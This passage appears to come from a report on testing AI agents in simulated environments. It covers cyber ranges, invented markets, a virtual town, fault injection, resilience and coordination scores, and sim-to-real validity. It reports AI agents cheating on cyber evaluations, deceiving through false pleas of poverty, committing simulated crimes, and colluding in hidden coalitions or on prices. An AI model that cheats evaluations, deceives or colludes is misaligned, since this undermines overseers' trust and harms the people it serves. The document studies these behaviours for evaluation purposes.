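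Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research areas. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The only measure of success was whether the model gained administrative control of the research area. AISI had not deliberately built in a route to that goal.

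Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, excluding one run lost to an infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model with a true success rate of 78% on this network would still succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably above 78%. The runs are much weaker evidence about performance on other networks, because they all used the same one.

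The conditions of the test limit the result further.

| Condition in Zero Energy | Effect on what the result means |
|---|---|
| No security staff and no AI system responding to alarms | It does not show whether the models could evade or outpace defenders |
| More internal access at the start than AISI intended | It does not show whether the models could get in from outside |
| The models' safeguards switched off | It shows what the models can do, and not what the public versions will agree to do |
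| Updates from before September 2026, and one Windows protection disabled | A fully updated network might hold out better |
| No cloud services, real users or old leftover systems | Most companies differ, in ways that could help or hinder an attacker |
| No human helping the model | A skilled person working with it might do better |

The extra access came from a configuration mistake. The models still had no login credentials, but AISI treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", the position of an intruder already inside the network. Mathur reports that the next version will test one starting position outside the network and one inside. Until then, nobody can tell how much of the success depended on the mistake.

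The absence of defenders matters because the attempts were long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, long enough that a staffed security team would have time to notice and respond. Earlier in 2026, AISI had acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. Zero Energy added automatic protection software, but no one to act on its warnings. An agent that loses nothing by being noticed has little reason to avoid detection, so it may behave differently in the range than it would against a company with active defenders.

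A range like this therefore measures only part of resilience. It shows whether a network can be breached, but not how well it recovers, because recovery depends on people who detect the intrusion, isolate machines and restore services. Testers could add human defenders, at great expense, or defending agents, whose skill would affect the score. Project Bluebird faces the same choice over who should control the sectors next to a simulated one.

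Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a similar caution from Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, who warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The result is therefore still alarming for a firm with weak controls and, like the simulated network, nobody watching its systems.

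A yes-or-no score doesn't show whether a model cheated. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When a model can reach the scored outcome by an unintended route, the tester has to read the record of the run before counting it as a success.

### A market with invented restaurants

Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) to study what happens when AI agents act for both buyers and sellers. Every customer has an assistant agent and every business has a service agent. The agents connect to a central server, much as software connects to Shopify or eBay, and can search for businesses, send messages, propose orders, pay and fetch replies. Agents look up the available actions on the server, so the researchers can add refunds or reviews later without rewriting every agent.

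The simulation reproduces the steps of a purchase. An assistant starts without information about which restaurant can serve its customer or at what price, and the restaurant has no information about the customer's budget. The people and businesses are synthetic. In the larger version, there are 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities, such as live music or outdoor seating.

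The server holds the list of businesses, the messages and the payments. Researchers can begin again with the same customers and menus, and Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times. They scored a customer's purchase by

U = V × F − P

Here P is the price paid. F is 1 if the order includes every requested item and the restaurant has every requested amenity, and 0 otherwise. V, the value of a satisfied request, is twice the average total price of the items. Suppose a customer wants nachos, a drink and outdoor seating, and the food costs $15 on average, so that V is $30. A restaurant that offers everything for $14 gives the customer a score of 16. One that sells the same food for $12 but has no outdoor seating gives a score of −12, although many real customers would be willing to eat indoors.

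The total over all customers is the market's consumer welfare. Because the researchers invented every menu and preference, they can calculate the best achievable total, which nobody can do for a real city's restaurants. They can also calculate the total for simpler strategies, such as buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right food regardless of amenities. When the assistants received the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best total. When the assistants had to search by keyword, the commercial models did worse, though most still beat the cheapest-restaurant strategy.

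When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. The models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. The researchers suspect that the welfare loss comes partly from their own design, in which a longer list encourages more conversations with unsuitable restaurants and so more bad early offers. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose better.

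The agents' preference for early offers could well appear in a live market, but the simulation doesn't establish which restaurants would gain from it. In the simulation, a reply's speed depends on the researchers' models and computers, while in a city it would depend on each restaurant's software.

Two simplifications limit what testers can learn about groups from the market. The researchers wrote the orders so that no customer's order is contained in another's, which means a proposal tailored to one customer will not satisfy the next. The business records list each business's name, description, menu and amenities, but not its number of tables or stock level. Customers therefore rarely interfere with one another. The crate shortage, in which ten sensible buyers overwhelmed the cheaper supplier, could not arise in a market built from these records. Testers who want to study that kind of failure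 would have to add capacity limits and make prices change with orders.

An invented market allows experiments that would be illegal or cruel in a real one. Bansal and colleagues had simulated restaurants advertise fake awards, make up reviews and spread false health warnings about competitors, to see which tricks would mislead the assistants.

### Fifteen days in an invented town

The company Emergence AI built a virtual town in which language-model agents operate for weeks without a reset. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four copies each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

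The town has more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall where agents vote on proposals. Its weather matches New York's, and agents can read live news and search the internet, but the town is not modelled on any particular place. A database stores every action, message, vote and memory. The agents keep their memories throughout, because Akkil and colleagues want to see small early differences build up. All five worlds began with the same roles, three credits per agent, empty memories and neutral relationships. A run cannot be repeated exactly with the live feeds on, but the researchers can switch them off.

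Akkil and colleagues report eleven indicators rather than a single score, including the number of surviving agents, the votes cast and the equality of wealth. They count a "crime" each time an agent successfully uses a tool to punch another agent, steal credits or set fire to a building.

Emergence AI reports in its own account, *Emergence World*, that the ten Gemini agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days and the ten Claude agents committed none. The Grok agents committed 183 in about four days, by which time all had died. The GPT-5-mini agents committed 2 but failed to keep themselves supplied with energy, and all died within a week.

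The totals exaggerate the difference between Gemini and Grok. Both groups committed about 4.6 crimes per agent per day, even without adjusting for the early deaths of some Grok agents. Crimes made up 5.3% of all actions for Gemini agents and 4.6% for Grok agents. Gemini's total is larger mainly because its agents lived longer.

Emergence AI ran each configuration "several times" but doesn't say how many, and its figures come from one representative run per world. According to both accounts, the overall pattern was consistent while the specific numbers varied, but neither gives the size of the variation. As the Beer Game showed, runs of a single model can differ widely under identical conditions. The ten agents in a world also punish and imitate one another for 15 days, so they aren't independent, and together they are closer to one observation than to ten. In the mixed world, two Gemini agents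 named Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 crimes, so a different first quarter of the run might have changed the total a great deal.

The company's page reports 352 crimes for the mixed world, but the paper reports 237. The paper also attributes 28 acts of arson to Flora in a table but 56 in its narrative.

The town's rules partly encouraged the violence, although they also forbade it. The instructions state that physical violence is criminal, and each of the three tools carries a warning. But every agent also has a need called Influence, which drains over time. Its instructions list ways to restore it, including to "assert social dominance through physical interactions", with punching and intimidation as examples. An agent also dies when its energy reaches zero, and it needs credits to recharge. It can earn credits by winning a vote on its achievements, or steal up to ten from a neighbour.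 The instructions for the conflict mediator role are to manufacture conflict, and they mention physical confrontations as a means. In the paper's appendix, Akkil and colleagues explain that the criminal tools exist to create moral dilemmas.

An agent that punches someone in this town is therefore breaking one sentence of its instructions and following another. This makes the 683 crimes weaker evidence of how Gemini agents would behave in an office where nobody suggests punching. The conflicting instructions do not explain the gap between the worlds, because the Claude agents received the same instructions and punched nobody. The design better fits a narrow reading, that the models responded differently to this particular conflict between rules and incentives. Akkil and colleagues go further and treat a high count under identical rules as a sign that the tendency belongs to the model. The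 study varied only the model, so it cannot show how many crimes would remain if the designers removed punching from the list of ways to gain influence.

Outside researchers have been similarly cautious. In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of Pathway AI, warned against overinterpreting single runs. Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University saw the town as a way to explore what could happen, not as a forecast.

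The company draws a stronger lesson from the mixed world, where it reports that Claude agents took up intimidation and theft. The evidence is thin. The two Claude agents took 8,168 actions in total, and one of them threatened Flora once and stole from her twice after she had twice burned down its home and the library.

The Grok agents changed much more. Their crime rate fell from 4.6% in the all-Grok world to 0.4% in the mixed world, which suggests that the other agents around them affected their behavior. But the roles also changed. In the all-Grok world, the conflict mediator was a Grok agent that was fighting within hours, while in the mixed world a Gemini agent had that role. A cleaner comparison would rotate the models through the roles over many runs.

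### Language models as officials and judges

Emergence World also uses language models to run its institutions. One acts as town hall administrator, marking proposals as passed and carrying them out. Others review the agents' blog posts and computer code. An error by one of these models changes the world for all the agents.

In the mixed world, the surviving agents voted to create a new resident called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The agents spent several days on a welcome procedure and published a letter to Lux. Akkil and colleagues later counted a claim about Lux among the agents' lies because no such agent existed, but the agent who made the claim may have trusted the town hall's record.

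The scoring also used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read all 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50 to find deception that did not involve a criminal tool. Akkil and colleagues then checked its accusations against the stored balances, votes and actions. They could confirm 12 of 28 accusations in the mixed world and 5 of 16 in the Gemini world. The model had treated truthful complaints about real thefts as fabrications, which would have penalised agents for reporting a crime. It also judged a world whose agents ran on a model from its own family, and nobody has measured how that affected what it missed.

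Counting only confirmed cases changes the ranking of the worlds. The Claude world had no crimes but the most verified deception, with 18 false pleas of poverty in which agents asked their neighbours for credits while still holding unspent ones. This count overstates how often agents did this, since one plea to five neighbours counts as five. Akkil and colleagues could confirm these cases because the town's database records every balance. They could not settle 17 other accusations in the mixed and Gemini worlds, mostly grand stories with no stored record to check.

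## How are resilience and coordination tested inside a twin?

In a resilience test, the tester runs a group of agents undisturbed, runs it again with one thing broken, and measures the difference. Akkil and colleagues could not make this comparison because they built the same temptations into all five of their towns.

The example here is an invented parcel firm with ten vans. Each van has an agent that plans its route, and an eleventh agent, the dispatcher, assigns parcels to the vans. The fleet normally delivers 100 parcels an hour. The firm has a digital twin of its streets, depots and orders, and wants to know what would happen if the dispatcher stopped working at noon.

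### Pairs of runs that differ in one thing

The test has five steps:

1. Run the twin many times with nothing broken.
2. Choose a disturbance, and fix its time, place and severity before seeing any results.
3. Repeat each of the earlier runs with the disturbance added and the same random draws for everything else.
4. Score the whole group in both sets of runs.
5. Change one thing at a time in the failed runs until the failure goes away.

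Reid and colleagues warn that a reworded prompt or a new tool can change how the group behaves, so the agents should run in the twin exactly as the firm will deploy them.

Matching the random draws makes small effects visible. Suppose the fleet's hourly deliveries vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 8 parcels, mostly because of traffic and order volume. The variance of the difference between two runs is

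2σ²(1 − r)

where σ is the standard deviation and r is the correlation between the runs. Unmatched runs have a correlation of zero, so the variance is 128, and the tester needs 128 pairs to estimate the average loss with a standard error of one parcel. If both runs in a pair have the same traffic and orders, and the correlation rises to 0.9, 13 pairs are enough.

Each random number has to be tied to a particular event in the simulation. If the program takes the next random number from a list whenever a van reaches a junction, one van taking a different road shifts every later number, and the two runs soon have different weather. Giving each road its own number for each hour avoids this. The language models' answers will still vary, so the tester needs several pairs of runs even for a single day's traffic.

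The tester also has to confirm that the disturbance happened. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scheduled 16,200 runs with a damaged message between language-model agents. The fault never took effect in 318 of these runs, and the researchers excluded them from their analysis of its effects. Counting them as faults the agents survived would have made the groups look more resilient. Messages in the undisturbed runs passed through the same fault-injecting software unchanged, so the software could not explain a difference between disturbed and undisturbed runs.

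Zhou and colleagues traced what happened after a fault to find the cause of a failure. In 110 runs on website administration tasks, an agent's report of what it had seen on a page never arrived. In 82 of these runs the agents later received another table of data, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. This suggests that the agents recover if they get a second look at the data. A tester could confirm this by forcing a second look in the 28 failed runs. *AgentCheck* (2026) presents a tool for this kind of check. After a developer fixes their agent, the tool repeats the same fault and tests whether that particular failure is gone.

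### What to break

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure during a test. In their 2025 toolkit for the Gradient Institute in Australia, Reid and colleagues suggest cutting communication, disabling tools, changing the environment without warning and inserting a malfunctioning agent. They also suggest giving agents contradictory goals, withholding information from some of them and setting deadlines that make them compete. The toolkit covers agents under one organisation's control, so it does not cover tests with an unfamiliar counterparty. Joint tests of agents with different owners require the owners' agreement.

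| Disturbance | In the parcel fleet | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Lost, late or partial messages | A van receives half of a changed address | Whether any agent notices the gap |
| A failed tool | The route planner returns errors for an hour | Whether agents retry, find another way or invent a route |
| A removed or faulty agent | The dispatcher stops, or assigns every parcel twice | Whether the others take over its work or ignore its mistakes |
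| A surge in demand | Orders double at noon | Which parcels wait, and whether vans queue at the same depot |
| An unfamiliar counterparty | A new depot's agent uses different codes for time slots | Whether the two agents check what the codes mean |

Zhou and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on messages, from more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks such as online shopping, software repair and office work. They compared three ways of organising the agents. In the sequential group, a planner instructed a worker, whose results went to a verifier and then to an agent that made the final decision. In the hierarchical group, one supervisor gave the worker its task and checked the results. The flat group had the same structure as the sequential one, plus a direct line from the worker to the decision-maker.

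With faults in their messages, the flat group succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential group in 3.3% and the hierarchical group in 3.2%. Much of the gap comes from the researchers' design, in which the direct line carried a copy of the worker's evidence from before the fault struck. The flat group's advantage came mostly from faults in the last handover, when the worker sent on its evidence. When the worker never received its instructions, it had no evidence to send on either line. In a follow-up study, agents could not recover the evidence when the same fault reached every line.

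Of the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, because the rest still looked like a normal message. In one run, a verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was missing, so the failure rates partly reflect strict marking.

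*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested agents by putting a program between them and their tools that made some calls fail permanently, briefly or on and off. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion, but the share did depend on the software around the model. Most of the faults were permanent, so the drop reflects harsh conditions. The experiment also measured how agents cope with broken tools, not how they work with one another. In groups of agents, Zhou and colleagues similarly found that switching to the flat structure rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching models rescued 0.2% to 4.5%.

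The Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing* warns that there are too many possible interactions to test comprehensively beyond small groups of agents. Five kinds of disturbance, each affecting one of the parcel firm's eleven agents in one of eight working hours, give 440 cases. There are 96,580 ways to combine two of these cases, and testing each combination with 13 pairs of runs would take more than 1.2 million pairs. Reid and colleagues advise testers to look first for the failures that would do the most damage. They want these testers to be independent of the development team, which has deadlines to meet.

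### Scoring resilience

A simple resilience score divides what the group achieved in a period after the disturbance by what it achieved in the same period undisturbed. When the dispatcher stops at noon, the fleet drops from 100 parcels an hour to 40, then recovers steadily over two hours. It averages 70 an hour during the recovery and delivers 140 parcels. In the next two hours it delivers 200. That makes 340 parcels in four hours, against 400 undisturbed, and a score of

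340 ÷ 400 = 0.85

The score depends on the length of the period. Over eight hours, the same failure still means 60 fewer parcels, but out of 800, so the score rises to 0.925. Testers therefore have to fix the period in advance. A single score also doesn't show how the loss was spread over time. A fleet that drops to 70 an hour, stays there for two hours and then recovers at once also scores 0.85. For a firm that delivers medicines, the drop to 40 may matter much more than the total, so a test report should also give the lowest level and the recovery time.

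*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) used a more elaborate score in a computer game. Players pick apples from six trees. The apples grow back, but a tree disappears for good once somebody takes its last apple. The researchers added a program that harvested greedily throughout, and they removed apples at random one to three times per game.

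They measured the apples left, the trees standing, how equally the players shared the harvest and how long each player waited between apples. For each measure, the score is

ρ = (t + F × f + R × r) ÷ (t + f + r)

Here t is the time before the disturbance, f the time from the disturbance to the worst point, and r the time from there to the end. F and R compare the disturbed game with the baseline during the fall and the recovery. The paper defines them as totals over time, which would count elapsed time twice, but the formula works if they are averages. An undisturbed game then scores 1. The parcel fleet's performance falls at once and averages 0.85 over the next four hours, so it scores 0.85 if the clock starts at noon. Starting the clock an hour earlier raises the score to 0.88 because the formula counts the calm hour as perfect, so a late disturbance looks milder than an early one.

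*Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024) introduced this method. It combines the four scores with a harmonic mean, which gives low values more weight. Three scores of 1 and one of 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.57, so dividing apples fairly does not make up for letting trees die. The combined score also rewards groups that handle later shocks better than earlier ones.

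Comparing different groups requires a common baseline, because a fleet that always delivers 50 parcels an hour scores a perfect 1 against its own record, even if other fleets deliver more. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents, so they scored every group against one baseline calculated from the typical results of all of them. The people stayed resilient as the shocks grew worse, while the agents' scores fell sharply when they couldn't communicate. Letting the agents exchange messages helped, but not enough to match the people. The study used one game and an old model, and newer models may do better.

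### Scoring coordination and detecting collusion

Testers can score coordination by dividing the group's result by the best result possible in the same conditions. The ten hardware shops needed 2,000 crates, and the suppliers could have shipped them all, but the shops received 1,200, so they scored 0.6. They would have scored 1 if they had split their orders evenly.

This calculation requires the best possible result, which Reid and colleagues note is generally available only in tests. A low score can also come from agents that are bad at their individual tasks. Suppose perfect planning would let the parcel fleet deliver 120 parcels an hour. One agent that plans all ten routes reaches 110, and the eleven separate agents reach 100, so the fleet scores 0.83. Of the 20 missing parcels, 10 come from the model's imperfect planning and 10 from dividing the work among agents. Reid and colleagues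 recommend this comparison with a single agent, along with comparisons against human teams and the system's own past performance.

The choice of whose result to measure matters most when agents collude. Two suppliers that agree to keep prices high are coordinating well, and their customers pay for it. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) uses a measure from earlier research on pricing algorithms:

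Δ = (π − πᴺ) ÷ (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ is the profit each would make if it set its best price in competition with the others, and πᴹ is the profit each would make if they priced like a single monopolist. If the suppliers would earn €1,000 a week each in competition and €2,000 as a monopoly, an average profit of €1,600 gives a score of 0.6. A tester can calculate πᴺ and πᴹ in an invented market because the demand formula is known.

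The researchers hold that only collusion can lift profits above the competitive level. But two agents that are poor at pricing could also both charge too much without colluding. To tell the difference, a tester can force one supplier to undercut the other for a week. If the rival responds with a sharp cut of its own and both prices then climb back, the agents appear to be enforcing an agreement. If the rival keeps pricing as before, it may just be poor at pricing.

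Collusion can also arise inside a team that is supposed to cooperate. *Colosseum* (2026) considers a coalition of two or more agents that pursues a hidden goal while appearing to work with the others. It measures regret, the gap between the team's result and the best possible result for its intended goal. For example, two vans might trade the easy parcels between themselves and leave the others with long drives. If the fleet then delivers 92 parcels when it could have delivered 100, the regret is 8. An honest fleet that makes mistakes also has some regret, so the tester needs a matched run without the coalition for comparison.

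### When agents fail for the same reason

Suppose the parcel firm has three agents check every address, and each misses 5% of the wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a wrong address in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125% of cases, or 1 in 8,000. If they all fail for the same reason, they miss it together in 5% of cases, or 1 in 20, so three checks protect the firm no better than one.

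Most real groups lie between these extremes. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, adapt a method from safety engineering that splits each agent's failures into a shared part and an independent part. With a shared failure rate c and an independent rate i, the chance that all three fail is

c + (1 − c) × i³

If a fifth of the address checkers' failures have a shared cause, c is 1% and i is about 4%. All three checkers then fail together in about 1% of cases, which is 80 times the rate for independent agents. Almost all of that 1% comes from c, so adding a fourth checker of the same kind would hardly help.

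Agents built on the same model appear to share many of their failures. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 generated missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the missions where either did. Some of this overlap may come from the handover, because the second agent starts from the first one's work. But giving the second agent a different model weakened the link between their failures, so the shared model was part of the cause. Choosing that different model from another company made no significant further difference.

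Different models are not fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer, and that errors were more correlated among more accurate models. Firms may therefore find it harder to get independent checks as models improve.

Majority voting among models does not eliminate errors. Tunctürk and colleagues had three different models read saved web pages and list the official hazard statements for nine chemicals. On the seven chemicals with several statements, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash made 7 in 69 and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 70. A majority vote failed in 1 run of 70. It protected against the weakest model's mistakes but did not clearly beat the best model alone. The researchers calculate that if the step that counts the votes failed 5% of the time, voting would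 lose most of its advantage over Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Reid and colleagues suggest testing for shared blind spots by giving every agent the same unfamiliar cases and recording how often they get the same ones wrong. Comparing the wording of their answers is less reliable, because agents can express the same mistake in different words.

### What a run of successes proves

If the fleet completes 300 independent runs without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. A system that fails in 1% of runs has a 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9% chance of passing all 300. After n independent runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failure-free runs. If each run represents a working day, a 1% rate means three or four serious failures a year.

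Repeating a scenario adds less evidence than running a new one. Tunctürk and colleagues had 267 usable answers from nine chemicals and put the effective number of independent tests between 9 and 267. If the parcel firm's 300 runs were ten repeats each of 30 different days, and the repeats of each day always gave the same result, they would count as only 30 runs, and the failure rate could be as high as 10%.

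The limit also applies only inside the twin. Reid and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for a less trustworthy simulation. If the simulation shows no failures, the result is zero whatever the factor, so the tester should multiply the upper limit instead. With a factor of 3, a limit of 1% becomes 3%. Long runs need a larger factor because small errors in the model build up over time.

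Reid and colleagues prefer deliberate disturbances to thousands of ordinary runs because they make rare failures easier to find. They advise testing in stages, from simple simulations to a realistic but isolated test, then a small pilot with close human supervision, and finally full use with monitoring. If the results of a later stage contradict those of an earlier one, the tester should find out why before going further.

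### Eight faults for a two-armed robot

In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) applied fault injection to programs that control a two-armed robot. They tested one program at a time on six tasks, such as handing over a block or opening a microwave. They call their simulator a digital twin, but the tests involved no physical robot, so it is a simulation by the National Academies' definition.

Embodied AI Safety Testing (EAST) works in three stages. The researchers first collected 107 reports of safety problems from 15 papers and used them to choose eight faults. The faults hide an object from the camera, delete an object from the instruction, swap two objects in the instruction, move an object, change its friction, override the gripper, delay one arm, or make one hand let go before the other is ready. The software then sets the list of tests and random seeds before running the tests and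 checking that each fault took effect. Finally, it checks the recorded movements against safety rules, separately from whether the robot finished the task.

The researchers compared EAST with two other ways of choosing faults, giving each 600 attempts. One picked at random from the permitted faults, and the other always used the first applicable rule.

| Result | EAST | Random choice | First applicable rule |
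|---|---|---|---|
| Valid tests | 515 | 546 | 600 |
| Valid tests in which the robot met the intended danger | 76% | 75% | 74% |
| Valid tests in which it broke a safety rule | 35% | 36% | 41% |
| Runs that broke a rule but finished the task | 82 | 93 | 106 |
| Combinations of task, program and fault with a valid test, out of 74 | 63 | 53–59 | 12 |
| Different patterns of unsafe behaviour found | 27 | 39 | 8 |

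EAST covered the most combinations, but random choice found more patterns of unsafe behaviour. EAST would suit testers who need to show that every kind of fault received attention, but random choice might be better for finding as many problems as possible.

Scoring only task completion can miss unsafe behavior. Of EAST's 182 unsafe runs, 82 (45%) finished the task and would have passed such a test. In one run, the researchers changed the instruction "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot released an object in the wrong position early on, then continued until the software recorded a success.

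It is less clear how many of the violations resulted from the faults. The 600 undisturbed runs had no safety failures, but the researchers count a violation as a safety failure only if the robot has met the intended danger, and undisturbed runs contain no such danger. In a separate experiment with 200 runs per fault, the robots behaved unsafely in 33.5% or 34% of runs for each of five very different faults. This could mean that the robots break some rules about a third of the time whatever the fault. Applying the same safety rules to the undisturbed runs would settle the question.

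The early release during a handover comes closest to a coordination failure, and all 200 runs that included it broke a safety rule. But a single program controlled both arms. With a separate agent for each arm, the test could also show whether one agent waits for the other.

### A jammer, a dead relay and a surge at once

*EdgeAgentX-DT* (Ray, 2025) disturbed a whole group of agents in several ways at once. Each of 20 mobile radios in a military network has an agent that learns how to route messages. The agents practise in a twin of the network, where a generative model creates difficult scenarios.

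Fifty seconds into the test, a jammer blocks about 80% of data packets within a kilometre. Traffic doubles from 55 to 85 seconds, and an important relay fails at 60 seconds. With ordinary routing, the network loses more than 60% of its capacity. With an earlier version of the agents, trained without the twin, it falls to about 50% of normal and recovers to 70% by 80 seconds. With the new agents, it falls to 70%, recovers to 90% by 70 seconds and delivers about 50% more data during the crisis than with the earlier version.

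The new agents had trained on combinations of disturbances like this one, so the test is weak evidence of how they would handle a new kind of disturbance. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. For jamming alone, the text gives a 15% loss of capacity for the new agents and 30% for the old ones, while a graph's caption gives a few percent and 10% to 15%. The text also describes one learning curve as hypothetical. The "real" network was a simulation, and Ray left field trials to future work, so none of the gains have been checked outside simulation.

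## How is the faithfulness of a twin measured?

How much a test like Ray's reveals about a real network depends on how faithfully the simulation imitates it. Keane and colleagues, who are working out how to show that the London airspace twin is good enough, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match measurements of the real system, such as how close a simulated aircraft is to its radar track after one minute. Fidelity is how realistically the model represents the real system, and it has three parts.

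Completeness is whether the model contains everything relevant. The airspace twin is incomplete because it lacks holding patterns. Resolution is whether each thing has enough detail. A twin that updated aircraft positions once a minute could not test an agent that has to keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart, because an airliner at 450 knots flies 7.5 nautical miles in that time. Plausibility is whether the model obeys physical laws and behaves as experts expect. An airliner that climbed 30,000 feet in a minute would be implausible.

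A model can be accurate without fidelity. A formula that extends last year's sales might forecast the ten hardware shops' total demand to within 2%, but nobody could test purchasing agents in it because it contains no suppliers. Conversely, a replica with every supplier, lorry and shelf could still have the wrong delivery times. Leaving out a supplier removes some failures from the test, while a wrong delivery time changes how often failures happen.

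### Verification, validation and uncertainty

The National Academies distinguish three tasks. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve. Validation checks how well the model represents the real world for its intended use. Uncertainty quantification measures how uncertain the model's results are and where the uncertainty comes from.

Suppose a twin of the ten shops limits each supplier to 600 crates a week. Verification would catch a bug that lets a supplier ship 610. Validation would show that a real supplier can ship only 450, a mistake that checking the code would not find. Uncertainty quantification would show that the real limit varies between 400 and 500 from week to week, so the twin should forecast shortages as a range.

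A twin has to pass these checks repeatedly, because the original, the sensors and the decisions people use the twin for all change. If a supplier opens a second warehouse, last year's validation no longer applies.

### Errors, spreads and ranges

The simplest measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between prediction and record. Errors usually grow with time, so the tester has to choose how far ahead the model predicts. Keane and colleagues use two intervals: one radar update, and the time from one controller instruction to the next. After each interval they return the simulated aircraft to its recorded track. They also split the error by direction, which helps find the cause. An aircraft too far along its route may have the wrong speed, one off to the side may have the wrong flight plan, and one at the wrong height may have started its descent at the wrong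 time.

An average error does not show whether the twin produces enough variety. Suppose four real flights take 600, 660, 720 and 780 seconds to descend, and a twin gives all four the average of 690 seconds. Its average matches the real one, but an agent tested in it would never meet a slow descent. A second twin produces 630, 690, 750 and 810 seconds, so its average is 30 seconds too high but its spread matches that of the real flights.

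Two measures compare whole sets of outcomes in this way. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap at any moment between the real and simulated shares of flights that have finished descending. It runs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets that do not overlap. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which the simulated values would have to shift to match the real ones, so it has the same units as those values. In the example, the first twin has a KS distance of 0.5 and a Wasserstein distance of 60 seconds. The second twin has 0.25 and 30 seconds, so it is closer on both measures despite its worse average.

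Coverage is how often the true outcome falls within the twin's predicted range. If a twin of the parcel fleet gives a 95% range for each day's deliveries, the true figure should fall inside that range on about 190 of 200 days. If it does so on only 150, the twin is overconfident, and an agent that plans around its ranges will leave too little margin. The ranges also need to be narrow, because a twin could achieve full coverage by predicting between zero and a million parcels every day. Keane and colleagues set a target of 95% coverage for the airspace twin. They also use the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome that occurred.

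The airspace team calculates these measures separately for each flight, so they would not show whether slow climbs happen at the same time as often as in real traffic. A tester could check this by also comparing how many flights climb slowly at once in the twin and in real traffic.

### A perfect ranking with the wrong scores

Testers often care more about whether an agent's score in the twin matches its score outside it than about one aircraft's path. Robotics has the clearest measures for this because researchers can run the same policy, the program that chooses a robot's actions, on both a simulated robot and a real one.

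Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of simulated attempts, and in 50%, 35% and 20% of real ones. The simulated scores are 1.6, 1.7 and 2 times too high. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains three measures that could be applied here:

- Spearman correlation compares the two rankings and ignores the scores. Both rankings are the same, so it is 1, the highest possible value.
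- Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Each drop of 20 points in simulation matches a drop of 15 in reality, so it is also 1.
- Mean maximum rank violation measures how costly the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, the tester finds the rivals that the simulation wrongly placed above or below it, takes the largest real gap among them, and averages these gaps over all the policies. Here it is 0. If the simulation had swapped the top two, which are 15 points apart in reality, it would be (15 + 15 + 0) ÷ 3 = 10 points.

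All three measures have perfect values, although every simulated score is far too high. The mean bias error, which *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses for surgical robots, does detect the problem. It is the average of simulated score minus real score, which here is (30 + 25 + 20) ÷ 3 = 25 points.

Somebody who only has to choose one of the three policies can rely on this simulation. Somebody who will deploy any policy that succeeds at least 60% of the time cannot, because the simulation would approve two policies and neither reaches 60% in reality. The tester could correct the scores, since in this example

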